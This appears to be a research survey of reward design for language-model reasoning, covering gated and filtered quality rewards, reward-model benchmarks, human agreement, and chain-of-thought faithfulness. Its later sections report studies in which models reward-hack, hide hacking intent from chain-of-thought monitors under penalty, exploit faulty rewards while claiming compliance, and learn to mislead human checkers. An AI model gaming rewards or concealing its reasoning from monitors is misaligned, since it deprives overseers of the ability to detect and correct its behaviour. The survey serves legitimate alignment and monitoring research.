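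A gate also works without a judge. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, trained models on questions about images and used a program to compare the result of each step with the results in a stored reference solution:

$$r = 0.10\,f + 0.25\,c + 0.75\,c\,m\,(1 + 0.15\,k)$$

Here *f* is 1 if the format is valid, *m* is the share of the model's steps whose results match the reference, and *k* is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. Suppose the reference solution to the dice question has the results 6, 36 and 1/6. Solution A matches all three and earns 1.21. Solution B has 3, 18 and 1/6, so one of its three steps matches and it earns 0.64. A wrong answer in a valid format earns at most 0.10.

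This separates A from B with little effort, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a sound solution that uses a different method could lose credit too. A policy could also raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning, because *m* is a share of the steps that the model wrote. A solution with the single step "the answer is 1/6" matches one step out of one and earns the full 1.21. Ding and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error.

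Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points over the models' starting points, but the training also included worked examples and exercises in spotting errors, so this figure does not isolate the gated reward's contribution.

### Trusting the quality score less when it disagrees

A gate treats every quality score for an accepted answer as equally reliable. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, instead reduce the influence of the quality score on questions where it seems to be wrong. Their rule compares the average quality score of the accepted rollouts, $\bar q_{\text{acc}}$, with that of the rejected ones, $\bar q_{\text{rej}}$:

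$$\gamma = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \bar q_{\text{acc}} \ge \bar q_{\text{rej}} \\ e^{\bar q_{\text{acc}} - \bar q_{\text{rej}}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is then

$$r = c + 0.3\,\gamma\,e^{-t/T}\,q$$

where *t* is the current training step and *T* is the total number of steps. The last exponential fades the quality score out, so its maximum contribution falls from 0.3 at the start to 0.11 at the end. Quality scores run from 0 to 1, which means that an accepted answer always beats a rejected one when the verdict is 1 or 0.

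In one of the paper's examples, several rollouts calculate a restaurant bill. A rollout with an arithmetic error got a quality score of 0.7, higher than a correct rollout's score, and the group's trust weight γ fell to 0.74. Tao and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested HERO's reward model on the rollouts from one training step. In 14% of the groups, the model separated accepted from rejected answers about as well as chance.

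The trust weight γ is a mild correction. Even if every accepted rollout scored 0 and every rejected one scored 1, γ would be 0.37, so the quality score would keep more than a third of its influence. The rule also treats any disagreement as an error in the quality score. In the dice example, the accepted solutions average 0.65 and the rejected ones 0.75, which lowers γ to 0.90, but only because the checker wrongly rejected C. If it had accepted C, both averages would be 0.7 and γ would be 1.

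Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. A larger language model had supplied the labels for the quality score. These are the results on three of the seven benchmarks:

| Reward | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 69.9% | 45.3% | 58.0% |
| Quality added, no trust weight or fading | 67.4% | 46.3% | 56.7% |
| Quality added, fading only | 70.2% | 47.8% | 60.0% |
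| Quality added, trust weight and fading | 71.3% | 48.8% | 61.3% |

Adding the quality score without fading or the trust weight made the model worse than plain GRPO on five of the seven benchmarks, even though a wrong answer could not receive a higher total than a right one. Fading recovered most of the loss, raising the MathVista score by 2.8 points and the MMMU score by 3.3. Adding the trust weight raised them by a further 1.1 and 1.3 points.

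The full method beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks, so it probably has some real benefit. How much the trust weight contributes is less clear. It added 1.1 points on MathVista, which is 11 of the test's 1,000 questions. A different trust weight, based on how much repeated quality scores for the same response varied, gave 69.1%, which is lower than the result with no trust weight. Differences of about a point on this test therefore seem to be weak evidence of a real effect.

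### Filtering instead of rewarding

A developer can also keep the quality score out of the reward and use it only to choose which rollouts to train on. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, call their version of this PROF. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts for a question, and a checker gives each one a verdict.
2. A process reward model scores every step, and the system averages the scores for each rollout. It subtracts 10 from the average if the rollout has only one step or has 30 or more, which effectively rules it out.
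3. The system keeps four rollouts, with as equal a split between accepted and rejected ones as possible.
4. Among the accepted rollouts, it keeps those with the highest averages. Among the rejected ones, it either chooses at random or keeps those with the lowest averages.
5. GRPO trains on the four rollouts, using only the checker's verdicts as rewards.

(As printed, the formula for rejected rollouts would keep those with the highest averages. This contradicts the paper's description and is probably a sign error.)

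If filtering uses the step averages as quality scores and keeps two of the four solutions to the dice question, it keeps A and discards B. If it selects rejected rollouts by score, it keeps D and discards C. Training then makes A more probable and D less probable, as a careful reader would want. The checker's mistake about C does no harm because C is left out of the update. Gates and bounded ranges cannot leave C out, because they must give every rollout a reward. Filtering shares the gate's weakness on questions with no accepted rollout, because all the remaining rewards are equal.

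Ye and colleagues compared PROF with plain GRPO and with a method that adds the average step score to the verdict. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests.

| Model | GRPO | Sum | PROF, random rejected rollouts | PROF, scored rejected rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

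The better version of PROF beat GRPO by about two or three points, but the better version differed between models, and one version fell below GRPO on Llama. PROF also generates twice as many rollouts as the GRPO runs in the table. The extra rollouts are probably not the main reason for the gain, since choosing rollouts at random did only slightly better than GRPO. When both methods used the same amount of compute, PROF still led by almost two points.

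It is clearer that the sum does harm than that the filter helps. On Llama, the sum lowered accuracy by almost eight points. In the run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions whose many easy steps raised the average step score. PROF uses the same step scores, but a policy cannot get a larger reward by padding a solution, although padding might help the solution pass the filter. The filter has more influence when there are more rollouts to choose from, and accuracy began to fall again as the number of rollouts rose towards 16.

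Unlike most of these studies, the paper also examined the reasoning. In one example, a model had to work out how many weighings it would take to find a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It began by weighing the two lightest against the two heaviest, which would not balance even if all four were genuine, but its final answer was correct. Claude found flaws in 26.3% of the solutions with correct answers that the 7-billion-parameter model produced before training. Discarding the half of these solutions with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random.

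By these figures, about 18% of the remaining solutions were flawed, so the filter reduces the flawed share by roughly a third. About two thirds of the solutions it discarded were sound. This is acceptable when extra rollouts take little compute, but a penalty based on the same scores would have mostly penalized sound solutions.

Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test solutions from the GRPO-trained model and 6% of those from the PROF-trained model. The researchers give no sample size for this audit. Distinguishing a two-point gap from chance would take about 1,300 audited solutions per model, so the audit does not establish that filtering improved the reasoning.

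The larger drop, from 26% to 8%, came with GRPO alone and conflicts with an earlier result. When Ding and colleagues trained the same base model on correct answers, the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed around 30%. They looked at training questions and used Qwen3-32B as the judge, while the 8% comes from test questions with Claude as the judge, so the two studies may have measured different things.

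## How well do these rewards agree with human readers?

Automatic graders can agree closely with experts about whether a finished proof is valid. The evidence that they agree with people about completeness and clarity is weaker, and most of the evidence on concision suggests poor agreement. Nearly all of this evidence comes from responses generated before any training on the graders' scores, and agreement on those responses often fails to predict how good a policy's responses will be after that training.

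Researchers can test agreement in three ways:

- A ranking test takes existing responses and checks whether the reward puts them in the same order as people do.
- A training test uses the reward to train a policy, then asks people whether the policy's reasoning has improved.
- A reader test measures whether the reasoning helps people to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A reward that passes one test can fail another. For example, a reward model might rank solution A to the dice question higher than solution D, as a careful reader would, but a policy trained on its scores might still learn to write increasingly polished versions of D. Readers might rate these highly and wrongly conclude that the probability of a seven is 1/11.

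Most studies of combined rewards report only whether the final answers were correct. Here is what some of the main ones tested:

| System | Main results | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| HERO | Answer accuracy | Nothing in the main tests |
| SophiaVL-R1 | Answer accuracy | Nothing in the main tests |
| RewardAgent | Choices between responses, then facts, constraints and conversation after training | Little, since the labels mostly record correct facts and met constraints |
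| RLBFF | Choices between responses, then conversation after training | Which of two responses satisfies a principle (487 pairs) |
| FAPO | Answer accuracy | Flaws in 60 correct solutions from each policy |
| SCOPE-RL | Answer accuracy and share of useful steps | Which of two correct solutions is better (200 pairs) |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Competition problems solved | Grades for proofs, both in training and at the end |

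None of these studies reports a test with human readers, and answer accuracy is not a dependable substitute for one. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compared accuracy with a measure of how verifiable the written reasoning is. The correlation was 0.17 in a smaller model, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.45 in a larger one.

### What accuracy on pairs hides

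A ranking test usually reports accuracy on pairs of responses:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on pairs, so a reward model with 75% accuracy is only halfway between guessing and perfection. Suppose a careful reader ranks the dice solutions A, C, B, D, and their quality scores, in that order, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. The scores agree with the reader on five of the six pairs, or 83%, because they wrongly put only D above B.

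Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally. Two reward models might each agree with human readers on 90% of pairs, but one makes scattered mistakes while the other overrates any solution that ends with "a quick check confirms this", a phrase that few of the test responses contain. Both models get the same score, but a policy trained on the second can raise its reward by adding the phrase to every solution.

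In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mathematical model of training to work out which reward errors matter. Overrating a bad response does little harm if the policy hardly ever writes it or if its score is still below the policy's average, but more if the policy often writes such responses and they score above average. Scoring mediocre responses too low can even help when the policy writes them often and rarely writes excellent ones, because it can keep the policy from getting stuck producing mediocre ones.

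If dice solution D had scored 0.65 instead of 0.7, it would still have outranked B, but the group's average would have been 0.69, so GRPO would have pushed the policy away from D. Shang and colleagues propose a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes of this kind. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

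*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one good response against three bad ones, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly to 25%. If the three comparisons were independent, a reward model that gets 80% of single comparisons right would pick the good response about 51% of the time. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and precise instructions. Two language models had to agree on the factual labels, programs checked whether responses followed the instructions, and the researchers checked the maths labels by hand after a majority vote. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that a reward model recognises correct responses, and weaker evidence that it favours the reasoning people prefer.

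In one experiment, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the picks well, with a correlation of 0.87. In a second experiment, each of 17 reward models provided the reward for training a policy with PPO, and the benchmark could identify only the weakest reward models. Those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they started from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts.

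Picking from 16 responses leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model scores only the sort of text the policy already writes. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including text unlike anything in the benchmark. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists correlation with the trained policy's performance among the requirements for a good benchmark, but few benchmarks seem to meet this requirement.

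Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. Neither the reward models' ordinary accuracy nor the improved versions of that measure had a correlation above 0.4 with the gains from training, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. They measured the gains by scores from ArmoRM, a reward model used in place of human judges, so the study doesn't show directly how accuracy relates to human opinion.

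*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers preferences that differ from person to person. Its rank correlations are 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for PPO, and two older benchmarks had lower correlations. All the published correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were ranked. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 could be due to chance.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of benchmark accuracy failing to predict training results. It trained the same policy with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved across a range of tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

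The judge RRM-32B gave reasons that did not match the reference reasons in 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one of the paper's illustrations, a judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply to a person who froze during a presentation, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on choices like these can learn to use bullet points rather than to be sympathetic.

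Lai and colleagues then compared the average performance of the trained policies with ordinary accuracy and with a measure that counted a choice only if the reason also matched. The last column below is calculated from their published scores for the six judges other than RRM-32B.

| Measure | Correlation with policy performance | Without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.65 to 0.81 |
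| Right choice for a matching reason | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.81 to 0.92 |

Accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of performance largely because of one judge. Among the other six, it predicted performance fairly well, though checking the reasons still worked better. The one judge still matters because developers most need to detect rewards that will ruin the policy, and only the measure that included reasons detected this one.

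Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for two of the benchmarks and merged people's comments into references for the third. It also decided whether each judge's reasons matched the references, so a match often means agreement with Gemini rather than with a person. The gains after training came mainly from conversation tests. All six policies in the paper's main comparison scored lower than the starting policy on the 2025 AIME and GPQA.

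A more accurate judge can be less useful for training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing. Those that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on existing stories, but those that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. No people read the new stories, and a larger judge decided which policies were better. That judge also answered immediately, so it may have shared the preferences of the judges that did well. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

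Some learned rewards stay accurate during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge estimated the probability that each of a run's 25,600 solutions was correct, and the researchers compared these estimates with the answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy had not found a way to inflate it. This comparison is a better check than a fixed benchmark because it uses the policy's own output as it changes. It was possible because the questions had known answers. A similar check on clarity would need people to read samples throughout training.

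### Medallists regrade 50 proofs

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, October 2026) compares an automated grader with International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, read olympiad proofs by other models alongside a reference solution. It gave 7 for a complete proof, 6 or 5 for a proof with one or two minor defects, and 0 for anything else. Scores of 5 or more counted as solved.

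The medallists graded 50 of these proofs without seeing the automated scores. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Automated score | Medallists gave 0 | Gave 5 | Gave 6 | Gave 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (14 proofs) | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (12 proofs) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 (12 proofs) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 (12 proofs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The medallists and the grader agreed on whether the proof was solved for 48 of the 50 proofs, but they gave the same score to only 30. The medallists gave the other 20 higher marks than the grader did. They gave full marks to half of the 24 proofs that the grader scored 5 or 6.

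Hasan and colleagues stratified the sample, choosing roughly equal numbers of proofs at each score, however common that score was. This helps show what each score means and makes the strictness in the middle of the scale easy to see, but it makes 96% (48 of 50) a poor estimate of agreement on all proofs. Both disagreements about solved status were among the 14 proofs with a score of 0, a disagreement rate of 14%. At that rate, overall agreement would be 90% if 70% of a policy's proofs scored 0, and 97% if only 20% did.

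The audit also covered few proofs at each score. It found no wrongly accepted proof among 36, but the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. The medallists graded separate sets of proofs, so the audit can't show how often two of them would have disagreed about the same proof.

The grader's strictness about minor defects would not matter for a gate that depends only on solved status, but it could do harm if the marks served as a quality score. Suppose a policy writes four proofs that a medallist would give full marks, and the grader gives them 5, 6, 7 and 7. GRPO would turn the grader's marks into advantages of −1.51, −0.30, +0.90 and +0.90, and push the policy strongly away from the first proof. The medallist's marks would produce no update because they are all equal.

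The audit also covered only proofs by policies that had not trained against the grader. A policy that had might learn to write wrong proofs that the grader accepts. Automated graders can also be too generous, as NVIDIA's judges were when they overscored two problems at the 2026 olympiad.

### What readers notice

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes solutions easier or harder for people to check. It trained a "helpful" policy to write correct solutions to school maths problems that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept. A "sneaky" policy learned to write wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and the verifier kept learning from both. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful policy's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky policy's, whose errors became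 more convincing. The helpful policy's reward depended on both correctness and a learned score. This suggests that a combined reward can make reasoning easier to check.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary preference training can unintentionally have a similar effect. Training did not make the model better at reading comprehension or programming, but people working under a time limit accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 on programming.

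In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) later examined which flaws readers miss. They showed each of 800 people a single example with a picture, a short moral scenario, and a model's reasoning and verdict. Some of the reasoning had no planted flaw, and the rest had one, which could be a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each person said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

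| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most readers didn't notice the missing steps, even though the researchers asked them directly whether there was an error. Readers who overlooked a flaw trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as those who saw reasoning without flaws, while readers who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating, so readers who overlooked them were not necessarily careless.

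Readers also reported errors more often when the wording was hedged (50.4% of cases) than when it was confident (40.5%). These figures seem to include the clean examples, because the average for flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%. Part of the difference could therefore come from fewer false alarms with confident wording. But the difference was largest for missing steps, where false alarms cannot explain it.

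The study shows how badly readers can check reasoning, but not whether they would have judged better without it, because everyone saw some reasoning with the verdict. Agreement with the verdict also correlated with trust (0.82), and people who agreed were less likely to report errors. Agreement might make readers less critical, or finding an error might make them disagree. Moral scenarios with pictures are also very different from maths, where a reader can recalculate a step. Even so, preference labels from readers like these would barely penalise a missing step, and a reward model trained on them would learn to penalise it just as little.

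### Validity, completeness, clarity and concision

The evidence for agreement with human readers is strongest for validity. The medallists' audit supports the ranking of existing proofs, at least when the grader has a reference solution. Experts also graded DeepSeekMath-V2's finished proofs, but those proofs came from a long search, so the grades don't show how often the trained policy produced a valid proof in a single attempt.

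High agreement between a reward and human readers on whether reasoning is complete could be a bad sign, because both may overlook the same missing steps. Park and colleagues gave their examples to six models, which detected between 30% and 68% of the missing steps but at least 70% of the contradictions. Detection of missing steps rose from 31% with a general request to look for errors to 79% with a list of error types, with false alarms on 20% of clean examples in both cases. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to half of the clean examples.

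Judges do better when they have a list of steps to look for. Hasan and colleagues gave a model three key steps from each reference proof and asked which ones appeared in the new proof. Its answers matched the medallists' in 140 of 150 cases. But a proof can lack a listed step and still be complete. In their worked example, the model and the medallist both marked one of the three steps absent but gave the proof full marks because it took a different route.

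Ranking tests, including RLBFF's, provide some support for rewarding clarity, although *Polyrating* found that people value readability more than model judges do. Experts who compared SCOPE-RL's solutions after training preferred them overall, but this does not show that they found them clearer. The 2024 experiment with a verifier provides more direct evidence because it measured whether people could check the solutions, although it covered only school maths.

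A developer could also leave the reasoning unchanged and have another model explain it. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for spoken answers and reports more natural and concise speech with little loss of accuracy. Three people listened to each of 60 examples and rated how concise and understandable it was. The method doesn't train a reward, but the same listening test would suit a policy trained with one.

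These rewards agree with human readers least reliably on concision. Training on HelpSteer3's mainly English preferences made a policy's responses much longer, and *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar failure in legal reasoning. In that study, the learned reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and answers grew by an average of 87 words until most reached the length limit. Correcting a reward for length before training doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), responses still became longer or shorter during training, depending on the strength of the correction.

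## What happens to written reasoning when it is rewarded?

Rewarding written reasoning changes what a model writes, but it doesn't necessarily change how the model reaches its answers. In small experiments, rewarding text that the answer depends on has made reasoning more informative. When models were strongly penalized for what their reasoning revealed, they learned to misbehave without mentioning it, which made the reasoning less informative.

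### Valid reasoning and faithful reasoning

A quality score depends only on the text, while faithfulness also depends on how a policy computed its answer. If the policy recalls the answer to the dice question and then writes out solution A's count, the written reasoning is valid but unfaithful. Solution D could be a faithful account of an invalid argument, if the policy actually treated the eleven totals as equally likely.

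Whether written reasoning needs to show how the model reached its answer depends on why someone is reading it. A mathematician checking a proof does not need to know if the model found the result in some other way. Someone overseeing a model that edits a company's software does need to know why it made a change, and a sound justification written afterwards could conceal the real reason.

### Labelling faithfulness from the text

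For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled almost 1,200 chains of thought from four models answering questions on logic, maths, common misconceptions and biology. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so the experts looked for signs in the text that the reasoning was unfaithful, such as a skipped step or an explanation that mentions only the evidence for the chosen answer. They labelled the examples separately, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they could not settle.

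| Answer | Reasoning labelled faithful | Reasoning labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of the correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning, and 48% of the wrong ones came with faithful reasoning. (The paper gives the share of examples outside the correct and faithful group as nearly 40%, but its counts make it 49%.)

However, the labels partly measure the quality of the argument, not whether it matches the model's actual reasoning. The experts attributed 58% of the unfaithful cases to gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. If a model remembered 1/6 and then wrote solution A's count, its argument would have none of these faults, and the experts would probably label it faithful. They could also label a model unfaithful for accurately reporting reasoning that was contradictory.

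Shen and colleagues then tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning, including random guessing. One was a judge that reads the whole text. Another, early answering, cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model still gives the same answer, which would suggest that it did not need the rest. These are the F1 scores for spotting unfaithful cases, averaged over the four sets of questions:

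| Model that wrote the reasoning | Random guessing | Early answering | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 40 | 71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26 | 27 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 46 | 47 |

The judge agreed with the experts most, as expected, since both rely on the text. Early answering tests the model's behaviour, and for two of the models it matched the experts barely better than guessing would. This comparison can't show whether early answering is a poor detector or the experts missed what it detects.

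Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write misleading explanations that are harder to spot. But part of the judge's decline in F1 occurred because GPT-4o mini and Gemini produced fewer unfaithful cases, which lowers F1 even for random guesses.

### Does the answer depend on the text?

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* uses two measures that don't need human labels. To measure causal importance, a program cuts the reasoning off after each token, forces the model to answer immediately, and records the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave. If this probability is $p_k$ after *k* tokens and $p_T$ after all *T* tokens, then

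$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose that at the end of its dice solution, the policy gives the answer 1/6 a probability of 0.9. If it had memorized the answer, that probability might have been 0.85 from the start, and each term in the sum would be about 0.003 (using natural logarithms). If it had to derive the answer by counting, the probability might have stayed at 0.1 until near the end, and most terms would be about 0.37.

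The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether the text leads a reader to the answer. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning, and GPT-4o mini draws a conclusion from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two conclusions match and 0 if they don't.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. Solution B would probably score 1 for sufficiency, because "3/18" leads any reader to the same number. Its causal importance could also be high if the policy relied on its two miscounts. Low causal importance also does not prove that the text is a false account, since a model might count internally and then write down the same count.

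The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 types of puzzle and maths problem, rewarding only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was more or less fixed before it wrote any reasoning. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", placeholder text from its prompt.

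The tasks where both measures ended low may not have required written reasoning. When the researchers trained the model to answer directly, it scored within about five points of the reasoning version on those tasks. On the other tasks, the reasoning version scored 18 points higher.

On the most difficult level of a standard maths set, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Rewarding answers can therefore strengthen the link between the written reasoning and the answer when the model needs to write to solve the problem. This is encouraging for combined rewards, which developers mostly use for maths.

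### Rewarding the link between text and answer

The researchers next added one of the two measures to the reward for the answer:

$$r = \text{answer score} + \alpha \cdot \text{sufficiency} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = \text{answer score} + \beta \cdot \text{causal importance}$$

A weight of 1 worked best in both cases. Both measures rose, and accuracy stayed close to that of answer-only training, which is perhaps surprising for a plain sum.

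A policy could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained after the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question. The best evidence against exploitation is that rewarding either sufficiency or causal importance usually raised the other. The causal-importance reward did not use GPT-4o mini, so a policy trained on that reward could not have learned GPT-4o mini's weaknesses.

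Worked examples also helped. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, the researchers first trained the model on 64 examples of reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, without the final answers. After the usual answer-only training, causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1, and accuracy rose too. All the models in the study had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the only "reader" was another language model.

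### Training models to keep quiet

Some developers use a second language model, called a monitor, to read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. Researchers describe reasoning as monitorable if it makes misbehaviour detectable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitorability an imperfect but promising opportunity for oversight. They warn that it may be fragile and urge developers to consider how training decisions affect it.

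OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives a well-known example of this fragility. Models often wrote openly that they planned to cheat on programming tasks, with phrases such as "Let's hack", so a monitor could catch them. OpenAI then trained the models with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged. A little of this training improved their behaviour, but too much taught them to hide their intent and continue cheating.

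Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a similar pattern in a small experimental run where the reward depended on the model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden from the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

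Anyone who judged that run by its reasoning alone would have concluded that hacking was declining. But most hacks still left some evidence in the text, so the monitor had lost only part of its value.

A quality score for reasoning could unintentionally penalize admitting a guess. Suppose a policy writes "I'll guess 1/6 and look for a reason" and then gives solution A's count. A reader would probably prefer the same solution without the opening sentence, and a reward model trained on readers' choices would probably score that version higher. The policy could raise its score by leaving out the only sentence that reveals the guess.

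Some accidental cases are less alarming. OpenAI mistakenly graded the reasoning of several models during training and found no clear loss of monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic accidentally did the same more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. It adds that later models could inherit the problem if developers begin training them on the affected models' reasoning.

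### Leaving the private reasoning alone

Many reasoning models write a long private chain of thought and then a shorter write-up for the user. A developer can apply the quality score only to the write-up. Google's comparison run supports this approach, because mentions of hacking didn't decline when the reward ignored the chain of thought.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found that excluding the reasoning from the reward does not protect it from a faulty reward for the output. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same prompts, giving one model in each pair a correct reward and the other a faulty one. Neither reward depended on the reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward went only to responses that exceeded it. The model learned to write as much as three times the limit,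 while still discussing in its reasoning how to stay within it.

Across three tasks and three models, the models trained with faulty rewards exploited them in 87% of their outputs on average. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these outputs. Yan and Hewitt also asked the monitor which kind of reward each model had been trained with. They scored it by multiplying the share of outputs it flagged from models trained with faulty rewards by the share it cleared from models trained with correct rewards. Random guessing would score 0.25, and the monitor averaged 0.17.

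The faults in this experiment were extreme. The faulty coding reward, for example, went only to programs that passed some tests and failed others, whereas an ordinary test suite with gaps also rewards correct programs. The word-limit task is closer to what happens in practice, since a reward model with a length bias also rewards extra words that nobody requested. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to be wordy without mentioning length in its reasoning.

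Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what the reward favours:

1. They collect rollouts with high and low rewards from different points in training.
2. A language model reads them and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. The researchers keep the description that most helps an untrained model to earn the reward.
4. They add it to the prompts and train the policy again.

The reasoning then contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method does not require anyone to know the fault in advance. It is less clear how much the model is reporting its own reasons and how much it is repeating the description it was given.

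Written reasoning may also become less informative for reasons unrelated to quality scores. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Better text prediction in the first stage of training and some changes to the models' architecture improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

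The evidence on control is not entirely consistent. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The finding about prediction has more support. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that are better at predicting text can do more without writing out their reasoning. As models improve, more problems may therefore become like the puzzles on which Qwen2.5-3B's answer was fixed before it wrote anything.

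### Rewarding validity, or measuring faithfulness separately

Another reply is to score the private reasoning for validity and ignore its tone. This score would not penalise "I'll guess 1/6" as long as a sound argument followed. One version is to penalise flawed positives, which Ding and colleagues found raised accuracy and reduced the number of detected flaws. But they did not test whether the remaining text was faithful. A policy that guesses an answer could respond to the penalty by attaching a valid proof to the guess. The proof would be useful to someone who wants one, but it would mislead anyone trying to learn where the answer came from.

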